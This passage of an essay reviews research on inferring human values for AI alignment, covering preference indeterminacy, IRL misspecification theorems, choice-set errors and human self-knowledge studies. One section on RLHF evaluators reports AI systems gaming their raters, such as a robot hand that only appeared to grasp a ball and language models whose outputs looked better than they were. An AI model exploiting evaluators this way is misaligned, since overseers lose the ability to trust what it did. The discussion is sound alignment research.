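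Infante and colleagues argue that this approach pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before they show up in behaviour. Psychologists can describe the shell in detail, but nobody explains how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

They give the example of an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money, and the median student treated the mug as worth \$3.12. The researchers gave other students the mug first and asked what price they would sell it for. The median was \$7.12. Losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one, but it would be hard to argue that this justifies more than doubling the price. That still doesn't tell us whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low.

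Removing a person's errors of reasoning need not reveal what she prefers if nothing else settles it. A defender of purification would say that the right price is the one she would give if she reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues test this idea with Joe, an ordinary man who tends to pick whichever food a cafeteria displays most prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but has the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi, a computer's memory and all the published information in the world. The position of the cream cake might still affect SuperReasoner's choice between cake and fruit, because even a cleverer man might first notice the food in front of him.

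Some choices are clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues mention households that pay more than they need to for exactly the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. We can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's mind, but we have no comparable way to rank mugs against money.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reaches a preference, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her preferences fit together. An economist could then ask which consistent preferences fit a person best without claiming that those preferences already exist in her head. This answers the psychological objection, but consistency alone isn't enough to choose between prices, because someone could consistently value the mug at either \$3.12 or \$7.12.

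### Values that don't share a scale

A person may also lack a single reward function because she cares about things that she can't measure against each other. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may have no preference between them and still not think them equally good. They call this a preferential gap.

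Offering a small payment can distinguish a gap in her preferences from a tie. Let $A$ be staying, $B$ be moving, and $A^+$ be staying with an extra \$100. If $A$ and $B$ were exactly equal, the extra \$100 would make her prefer $A^+$ to $B$. If she still can't decide, no reward function can represent her preferences. Any such function $U$ must have $U(A) = U(B)$, since she prefers neither, and $U(A^+) > U(A)$, since she would like the money. Together these imply $U(A^+) > U(B)$, a preference she doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that real people have such gaps.

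A machine that measures all her values on one scale will still produce numbers. If she has to choose and moves, a machine that assumes noisy rationality will treat the move as evidence that she values security more than freedom, and it might then trade away other freedoms on her behalf.

Even when people do weigh their values against each other, a single number leaves out their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or helpfulness, then combines these judgements as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides. For example, two people might both give a friend's novel 6 out of 10, one because it is funny but careless and the other because it is careful but dull. They would want different changes to the next draft.

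The paper therefore argues against using preferences as the general target for AI systems. It proposes that each system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Learning a reward function would remain suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

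This has the advantage that we might agree on how an assistant should treat a smoker who keeps changing his mind, even if there is no fact about what he wants overall. But a good assistant presumably has to find out a lot about what people want, so the standards would reduce the problem of inference, not remove it. People may also disagree about the standards as much as Bob's own preferences conflict.

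### No way to know, or nothing to know

Ariely and colleagues write that their students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve" personal values for ordinary products. These two possibilities are very different. A reward function is unidentifiable if there is a fact about it that even unlimited data can't reveal, and indeterminate if there is no fact to reveal. When the gym was open, Maya's liking for it was unidentifiable, because she was either sporty or indifferent and her behaviour fitted both. The price of a noise may be indeterminate until somebody asks about it.

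A reward function can be indeterminate in some places and definite in others. Nora might have no exact price for a mug but be certain that she wouldn't pay \$100 for it.

Predicting people more accurately doesn't automatically help, whether the reward is unidentifiable or indeterminate. For an unidentifiable reward, this follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. If the reward is indeterminate, a perfect model of Nora would predict that she asks \$7.12 for the mug when she owns it and treats it as worth \$3.12 when she doesn't, but it still wouldn't contain a single true price.

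A better model of how Nora produces her answers could help to show whether she has a stable value for the mug and owning it distorts the price she reports, or whether she builds the price from whatever cues are present when she is asked and would have stood by any figure within a wide range.

In one experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked 44 people whether they would listen to three different noises for money. They raised the offer with each noise for half of the people (10, 50, then 90 cents) and lowered it for the other half. For the first noise, 55% accepted 10 cents and 73% accepted 90 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. By the third, 41% accepted 10 cents and 82% accepted 90 cents. This hints that people had no firm price at the start and acquired one by answering. But with only 22 people in each group, the first comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

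Interpreting such evidence still requires a normative assumption about which of Nora's reactions to the mug count as her valuation.

If Nora has a definite value that the machine can't observe, it should look for better evidence. But if she has none, its questions may create the value they are supposed to measure. For example, if the machine began by mentioning a high price, she might later behave exactly as its estimate predicted, partly because it had mentioned that price.

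### Keeping only what no choice contradicts

Economists can compare a person's options without deciding whether she has a true preference. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank $x$ above $y$ only if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, however the choice is presented. They treat features such as the wording, the time of the choice or a number she has just heard as "ancillary conditions", which may change what she does but shouldn't affect anyone's view of what is good for her.

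Suppose Nora behaves like the median student in both mug experiments. She takes the mug over any amount below \$3.12 and the money over any amount above \$7.12, whether or not she already owns the mug. Between those prices, her choice depends on whether she owns it, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank the mug against the money. A machine could safely buy her a mug for \$2 and sell hers for \$10.

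The result is slightly weaker than a partial ordering, though people often call it one, because it need not be transitive. Take the student with the two bets. His prices imply that he would choose the long shot over 500 points, and 500 points over the safe bet. He also chooses the safe bet over the long shot, so his choices form a cycle. Suppose he takes the safe bet when all three are on offer. The rule then no longer ranks the points above the safe bet. It still ranks the safe bet above the long shot, and the long shot above the points, but it doesn't rank the safe bet above the points because he sometimes picks the points instead.

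Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule's rankings can never form a cycle. If $x$ ranked above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$, then a person offered all three could never choose any of them. So there is always at least one option on offer that no other ranks above.

The rule is so cautious that it is nearly useless for Bob. He chooses not to smoke in the morning and to smoke in the evening, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't resolve this kind of conflict. They allow an economist to discard some choices, such as those a person makes when confused, but someone then has to justify discarding Bob's evening choices rather than his morning ones. The rule also never overrules a choice that a person makes consistently, so if Bob smoked at every opportunity and never locked the drawer, it would rank smoking first even if he was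 addicted.

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about inferring values that behaviour has not revealed. He can be confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He doesn't need to have seen how the cousin behaves towards scorpions, because the cousin presumably values his health and a scorpion threatens it. Many of our values are means to other things we value, so a machine could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour.

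Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Standard IRL might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx would instead split the value of an outcome $o$ into its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, and the difference she expects it to make to other outcomes $x_i$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of $o$ is the expected value with $o$ minus the expected value without it. If flu is worth −100 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, then the vaccine is worth $-4 - (-10) = 6$. If she learned that she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her, but a machine that had recorded only "Miriam likes vaccines" would still book the appointment.

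This restores some of the reasons a single scale leaves out, and it lets a machine make predictions about disasters that have never happened. But de Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts and gives each one a number, which he defines as how the person would judge the outcome if she encountered it. People's judgement of the noise depended on which question they were asked first.

The structure can still be useful when the numbers are uncertain or don't exist. Suppose there is no exact figure for how bad flu is for Miriam, but anything between −50 and −150 would be reasonable. The vaccine is then worth between 3 and 9, so if the injection is no worse than −2 for her, she should have it whichever reasonable figure is used. A similar calculation could show that Bob values quitting because he wants to stay healthy for his children, but not how much the pleasure of smoking should count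 against that if he enjoys smoking for its own sake and has never settled the question himself.

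## How much error in the model of the person the inference can survive

Suppose Bob does have definite values, and a perfect model of his behaviour would reveal them. People are so complicated that nobody will ever have that model. In practice, we need to know whether a nearly correct model of how people act gives a nearly correct reward function for what they want. If it does, advances in psychology should help machines understand our preferences. If it doesn't, a model of people could keep improving for years while its conclusions about their values stayed badly wrong.

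### Robustness to a wrong model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make this question precise. Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and $g$ the person's real planner. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is $R^\star$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^\star)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on some $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^\star)$. The model $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if

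$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2$$

so whatever the observer infers lies within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ would be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if it were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that $f$ treats as impossible.

The distance $d$ between two reward functions runs from 0 to 1 and tracks worst-case regret. It is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an error of 0.5 is about what the observer would get by picking a reward function at random.

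Noisy rationality and maximal causal entropy both rank policies correctly when they are the right model. For any model with this property, Skalse and Abate prove that $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to a different planner $g$ exactly when

$$g = f \circ t \quad \text{for some } t \text{ with } d(R, t(R)) \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every } R$$

where $t$ turns each reward function into another one. In words, the observer can tolerate a person who acts just as the model would expect of someone with slightly different wants. The proof is short. If $g = f \circ t$, the observer infers something equivalent to $t(R^\star)$, which is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^\star$. Conversely, if the inference is always within $\varepsilon$, we can let $t(R)$ be whatever the observer would infer about a person whose reward function is $R$.

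This covers every possible error, but it is hard to apply directly because checking it requires knowing how the observer would interpret the real person's behaviour. Particular errors are easier to examine.

### What each model tolerates

A wrong noise level does little harm. Someone with $\beta = 1$ acts exactly like someone with $\beta = 2$ whose rewards are half as large. If Nora's $\beta$ is 1 and an observer assumes 2, the observer will infer rewards half their true size, which doesn't change how her policies rank. The same is true of $\lambda$ in the maximal causal entropy model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is the only kind of error in either model that is guaranteed to leave the whole ranking exactly right.

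Noisy rationality tolerates much more if the observer only needs to know which policies are best. It gets these right for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and whose most frequent action in every state is the best one:

$$\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The pattern of Nora's other choices doesn't matter. She could be careful on Mondays and careless on Fridays, and the observer would still find her best policy.

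This condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so the guarantee fails once someone's most common choice can be a mistake. For example, Alice put off her paper on eight mornings out of nine, and Bob smokes every day though he may be better off not smoking.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates when only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates when the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
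| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, provided the best action is always the most common | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong $\lambda$ |

An observer can also draw the wrong conclusion by mistaking either noisy model for the other. The entropy maximiser usually chose the door with more options behind it, even though the other door led to a higher reward. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would wrongly conclude that the door chosen more often was the better one.

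### A slightly wrong discount factor

Economists' estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary widely, so an observer will probably get a person's discount factor at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. The only exception is an environment where the person's actions don't affect where they go.

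The reason is potential shaping, which moves reward between the present and the future without changing behaviour. Behaviour stays the same only if the amounts moved balance at the person's own discount factor, and then they don't balance at any other.

Suppose Nora can go straight home, which gives her a reward of 0, or go to an evening class and come home one step later. Her real discount factor is 0.9, and the observer assumes 0.91. She might hate the class (−90) but be overjoyed to get home from it (100), or she might love the class (90) and dread the journey home (−100). In both cases going to the class is worth 0 to her, since $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. She therefore goes half the time in either case, and the observer can't tell from her behaviour which one is true.

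If 0.9 reflects slight short-sightedness and 0.91 is the right figure for judging what is good for Nora, the Nora who hates the class would gain 1 by going and the Nora who loves it would lose 1. Their reward functions are then 1 apart, so whatever the observer infers is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

Even if 0.9 is the right figure, the observer still has a problem, because rewards of −91 and 100 fit her behaviour at 0.91, and so do rewards of 91 and −100. A machine that later planned with 0.9 would keep her away from the class if it used the first pair and send her there if it used the second.

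Errors in the discount factor cancel in one case, when a machine uses the same wrong factor to infer a noisily rational person's rewards and then to plan in the same environment. But the machine then takes the person's most frequent action, which it could have done without inferring any rewards.

Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for errors about where actions lead. In their example, the ground is slippery, so a step to the right is equally likely to take a walker straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One walker might get a reward of 1 for each move, while another might get 2 for each diagonal and −1 for going straight. Both average 1 per step, so both head right. An observer who wrongly thinks the ground is dry can't tell the two walkers apart, even though on dry ground every step would go straight and the second walker would lose 1 each time she stepped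 right.

These examples depend on unusual reward functions. In Nora's case, the distortion is the error in the discount factor multiplied by the hidden reward, or $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. If no hidden reward could exceed 1, the distortion would be at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but the person's true reward function would then have to satisfy the restriction.

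### Small errors in predicted behaviour

An observer might be wrong about the planner in some other way and still predict behaviour almost perfectly. Skalse and Abate ask when a model is robust to every planner whose policies differ from the model's by at most $\delta$. They prove that a model is robust in this sense only if reward functions more than $\varepsilon$ apart always produce policies more than $\delta$ apart. They also prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this requirement, for any $\delta$ above zero and any $\varepsilon$ below 1. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards produce only small changes in behaviour, as they do in both noisy models.

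Two people who are nearly indifferent between tea and coffee show why. One gets 0.01 more reward from tea than from coffee, and the other gets 0.01 less. With $\beta = 1$, the first chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance between them is 1, but a model that was wrong by half a percentage point could confuse the two people. Considering only people with large rewards wouldn't help, because adding 1,000 to the reward for both drinks wouldn't change anyone's choices.

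Serving the wrong drink here makes the person only 0.01 worse off. The distance treats this as a total failure because it measures loss as a share of what is at stake, which is very little. But the observer may not know how little is at stake, because someone who gets 10 more from tea and chooses very carelessly, with $\beta = 0.001$, also picks tea 50.25% of the time.

### When reward errors stay in proportion

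Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they start with a negative result. They consider an observer who picks the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable. They prove that, for any record of continuous actions and any assumed model, the person's true planner can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a squared error in $\theta$ of more than half the largest possible. This can happen even when each recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

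Suppose people can set a dimmer switch anywhere from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Those who like the dark are also strongly drawn to a tiny range of settings at the very top, but the range is so narrow that they hardly ever choose it. A model that leaves out this quirk therefore predicts their choices almost perfectly. But if an observer using that model sees only that someone chose exactly 1, he will conclude that she loves bright light, when the quirk makes it far more likely that she prefers the dark.

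Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the very actions that the observer recorded. Their main theorem gives conditions under which a better model does guarantee a better inference:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^\star \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^\star(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \Big]$$

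$\theta^\star$ stands for the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model $\tilde\pi$, given the true parameters, predicts the real policy $\pi^\star$, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the model's fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values.

With unlimited data, the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters can't exceed $2/c$ times $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The model's misfit can't be negative at the inferred parameters, and it equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ at the true ones. The bound follows because the misfit must grow by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

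The theorem requires the choice probabilities to be strongly log-concave in the rewards. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple three-by-three grid that violates this condition, where going up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

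The condition also requires every change in the rewards to affect behaviour. At the open gym, changing Maya from indifferent to sporty doesn't alter her choices, so $c$ would be zero and the bound infinite. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They add that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

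The two sets of theorems are consistent. Small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward where behaviour barely depends on the reward, but the errors stay proportionate where behaviour depends on it strongly. Observing the person in more varied environments can therefore make an imperfect model safer to use. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for imperfect experts relies on this variety.

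Hong and colleagues also tested their idea in simulations. In three grids of 32 squares, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. The simulated people either underestimated their 30% chance of slipping or were short-sighted. In a second test, the observer watched landings in the video game Lunar Lander and had to infer where the landing pad was. In both tests, a small error in the model of the person led to a small error in the inferred reward.

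Ten real people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and gave the observer a series of models, ranging from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The observer inferred the position of the pad more accurately as the model came closer to the imitation.

This is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, which leaves little room for hidden differences like those between the two Mayas. The models in the last test also improved by moving straight towards the right answer, whereas psychologists may correct one bias and leave another that used to offset it. The theoretical bound adds little reassurance because it is far too high to be useful here. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a true discount factor of 0.98, as in the grids, mistaking the factor for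 0.97 gives an upper limit of 500 on the divergence.

### Options the person never considered

An observer can understand how someone chooses and still be wrong about which options she was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

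More data makes this worse. If she buys the flashy packet ten times, a robot that assumes noisy rationality could become as overconfident as the observer who watched Bob smoke for ten days. A robot that knew she had noticed only one packet would learn nothing from her purchases about which packet she prefers.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best path she knew, and the robot made a wrong assumption about which other paths she could have shown it. For each type of error, they ran 24 cases and measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew her real options. The median loss was zero for every type, because the two robots usually chose the same plan.

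Some cases were much worse than average. The worst occurred when only the robot had considered the best path and it had missed some of the person's options. Losses could then be ten times higher than the maximum when the person knew the best path or the robot knew all her options. In the extreme case, the path she chose is the worst of those the robot thinks she had, so the robot concludes that she wants the opposite of what she wants.

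An innocent misunderstanding can have a similar effect. In another grid, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because she took the word "goal" to mean that they had to. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and inferred that she had rejected a path that avoided the lava altogether, so it badly misjudged how she felt about lava.

Some of these errors cancel on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the smaller set for the larger as the larger for the smaller. Then each harmful error is matched by an equally helpful one with the two sets swapped, so the expected loss is zero. The shopper doesn't meet the first condition, since she might well have bought the plain packet if she had noticed it.

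### Ninety-nine days of boring work

The model that best predicts a person's actions can still be wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans, who described Alice's procrastination, also give an example of this. Suppose someone does a dull task every day for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which she enjoys dull work predicts 99% of her actions correctly. A model with the right goal and a perfect account of her planning would predict 100%. But if it has the right goal and wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, it gets 98%, less than the model that is completely wrong about what she wants.

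Scoring the models on the probabilities they give to her actions helps a little. Suppose the "enjoys dull work" model gives a 99% probability to dull work every day. It gives her choice on day 100 a probability of only 1%, so the probability it gives to the whole record is $0.99^{99} \times 0.01$, or about 0.4%. A model with the right goal scores higher if it gives her actual choice a probability of at least 95% every day. If it gives only 90%, its probability for the whole record is more than 100 times lower than that of the "enjoys dull work" model.

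Looking more closely at her behaviour might reveal her goal. A student working towards an exam reads different pages from one reading for fun, so understanding the goal should improve detailed predictions. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but warn that understanding what underlies behaviour doesn't always improve predictions. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet when Steinhardt and Evans wrote in 2017, the models that best predicted the next word didn't build that structure in.

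The two models clearly differ when the student is offered a shortcut. If she could get the same qualification tomorrow, the "enjoys dull work" model predicts that she would still study for the other 98 days. We can learn more about her values from one such observation than from three months of correct predictions.

This is why a machine with a good but imperfect model of people can't rely on its overall accuracy. Suppose it predicts the probability of every choice Nora makes to within one percentage point. Without further assumptions, the theorems put no limit on how much of the value at stake it could lose by acting on the rewards it infers. To get a limit, its designers would have to show that the reward functions it might confuse would lead Nora to behave noticeably differently in some situations, and then test its predictions in those situations. For Bob, even that may not be enough,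 since either enjoyment or addiction could lead him to turn down an effective treatment.

### Judges who cannot see everything

People who rate an AI system's work, as in RLHF, can also have false beliefs about what they are rating. In one early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, so the evaluators rewarded it even though it hadn't grasped the ball. Language models have also written answers and programs that seemed better than they were to people who had little time to check them.

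Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. If she praises the hand because she thinks it is holding the ball, the system should learn that she values holding the ball. Leon Lang and other colleagues explored this idea in 2024, treating a belief as a probability distribution over every sequence of events that might have happened. They showed in small theoretical examples that modelling such beliefs can help a system learn from feedback. Lang and Forré think real people don't form beliefs that detailed, so they represent a belief as a list of features instead.

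Let $r_i$ be how much the evaluator values feature $i$. For a course of events $\xi$ and what she sees of it, $o$, the true value and her rating are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \phi_i(\xi)\, r_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_i b_i(o)\, r_i$$

where $\phi_i(\xi)$ is how far the feature is really present and $b_i(o)$ is how far she believes it is. If we know her beliefs and her ratings, we can try to solve for the values $r_i$ and use them to judge what really happened.

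Sometimes a person's ratings don't contain enough information to work out how much she values each feature of an outcome. Suppose she cares about whether the hand holds the ball and whether it leaves the table undamaged. If in every video she believes either that both are true or that neither is, a rating of 15 shows only that the two together are worth 15. Her rating of a video in which she believes the hand has the ball but has scratched the table would separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across the videos are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur.

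Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré also ask when an inexact model of the evaluator's beliefs is good enough. They prove that an inexact model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. One way to meet the first condition is to include far more features than the evaluator uses, as long as her features can be built by scaling and adding those in the model. They suggest taking these features from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

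A longer list of features makes it easier to cover the evaluator's real concerns, but it also adds values to solve for, so her ratings are less likely to determine them all. Errors about her beliefs may also matter more here than in ordinary IRL, because a system in training can find and exploit them. If the belief model assumes that she can tell when the hand is only in front of the ball, and she can't, the system will again earn rewards for holding nothing.

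## Whether machines predict people better than people predict themselves

A machine's model of Bob can contain many errors and still be better than Bob's model of himself. It might predict his smoking, explain it, or represent his values more accurately than he does. Psychologists have spent decades documenting people's mistakes about themselves, mainly in their forecasts and explanations. More recently, researchers have built AI models that imitate individual people. But the best-known tests of these models don't include people's own forecasts of the same behaviour, so they can't directly show whether the model or the person predicts it better.

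### Forecasting one's own behaviour

In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked university students whether they would buy a daffodil at an upcoming charity sale. Of these students, 83% said they would. On average, they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one, but only 43% did. The students predicted other people's generosity more accurately than their own.

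The students' forecasts may still have been useful. A machine that predicted nobody would buy a daffodil would have been right for about 57% of the students. Their own forecasts could have been right for up to 60%, if every buyer had expected to buy one. In 2006, Epley and Dunning found that people's forecasts of their own behaviour were more biased than their peers' forecasts, but better at separating those who would do something from those who wouldn't. A machine could therefore ask people what they will do and lower their estimates to correct for the bias.

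*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews research on where the bias comes from. People forecast their own behaviour by imagining their plan working, and give too little weight to how similar plans turned out before. Their peers rely more on past results than on hopes, which is why they predict someone's exam score, for example, better than that person does.

This advantage doesn't always hold outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues studied Manifold, a website where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions and the price of a bet serves as a probability. They collected 6,150 markets in which 1,660 people had asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The final prices implied that the answer would be yes 49.4% of the time, but the actual rate was 45.0%. For comparable questions about outside events, the gap was 0.9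 percentage points.

The crowd overestimated people's chances of meeting their personal goals, even in markets where the person concerned never traded. Most markets opened at 50%. On questions about outside events, traders soon pushed the price down towards the rate at which such events happen, but they barely did so for personal goals. Traders who had interacted with the person before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side.

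Much of the correction came from the people themselves. Their orders accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with only 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. But the correction came late, so it may not show that people know themselves better than the crowd does. By Friday, someone who planned three trips to the gym may know that she has been only once, which the crowd can't see. She also controls the outcome, so she could go to the gym to win her bet.

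Chen and colleagues corrected the prices with a formula learned from earlier markets, which improved later forecasts by only 1.5%. The prices were poor at distinguishing people who would succeed from those who would fail, and lowering every price doesn't fix that. To tell them apart, a machine would need information about each person, and that person is often the one who has it.

Even a simple machine can predict Bob better than he predicts himself. If he has smoked a dozen cigarettes a day for ten years and announces every Sunday that he will stop, the rule that he will do the same as yesterday is more accurate than his own forecasts. But this rule will be wrong on the day he finally stops, which is the day his friends would most like to predict.

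### Explaining one's own choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

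People also reported influences that weren't there. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, though it had no detectable effect. Other students read part of a novel and said that a certain passage had added to its emotional impact. It hadn't, but students who had read a version without the passage predicted the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson took such agreement as a sign that people often explain their behaviour with general theories that any outsider could apply.

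These studies don't show that outsiders are better judges of what influences people than the people themselves. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, yet their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They discovered the real influences only by running the experiments, which revealed effects on the group rather than on each person. We can't tell which shoppers the position of the stockings swayed, because someone who took the right-hand pair might have taken it anyway.

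*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves making it. A shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair in turn and the last seemed softest, without knowing why it did.

In a later experiment, individual people gave false explanations for their choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of 354 such trials. Even including trials where people said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more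 than 26%.

People's explanations for choices they hadn't made were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for real ones. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so those features couldn't have been the reason for the original choice. Others fitted only the original face, which suggests that people still had some memory of the real reason.

The basic result has held up, but how often people notice a swap depends on the task. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that volunteers in Singapore immediately noticed 16.9% of swaps in a computerised version. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people who had to identify someone noticed 18.9% immediately and 60.9% at some point. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the original procedure in *A gap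 in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, but had an expert interviewer help people describe some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. Bob's first answer about why he smokes may therefore be much worse than the one he would give after careful questioning.

Some people in these experiments may also have been correctly describing preferences that had just changed. In the Singapore study, people's preferences shifted towards the faces they had been led to believe they chose. The shift lasted for minutes but was gone days or weeks later.

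*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for self-knowledge. Each participant made 100 choices between rental homes or between films. The options differed in nine attributes, which for homes included size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices, a method close to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

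The reported and estimated weights agreed well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of weights rose and fell in perfect proportion, and 0 means no linear relationship. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* puts the usual range in earlier studies at 0.40 to 0.70. When Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision researchers, their average prediction of the correlation was only 0.44.

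About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those people. Earlier studies may have found less self-knowledge partly because researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds the results. Only 40% of these participants did. The others took shortcuts, and a model that leaves out shortcuts can make an accurate report look wrong.

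Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's choices and work out the weights. These observers saw all 100 choices and earned more if they were accurate, but their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the participants. So participants apparently knew something about their decisions that an outsider couldn't easily infer from behaviour.

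People were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the whole method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing.

This doesn't settle whether a machine could explain people's choices better than they can, because the researchers treated the estimated weights as correct and counted participants as wrong when they disagreed with them. That is reasonable for choices between made-up homes, and the researchers checked that their method could recover the weights of simulated decision-makers. Bob's smoking has no known correct explanation to compare against, so a machine that attributed it to his coffee would have to test that idea with the kind of experiment Nisbett and Wilson ran.

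### Describing one's own character

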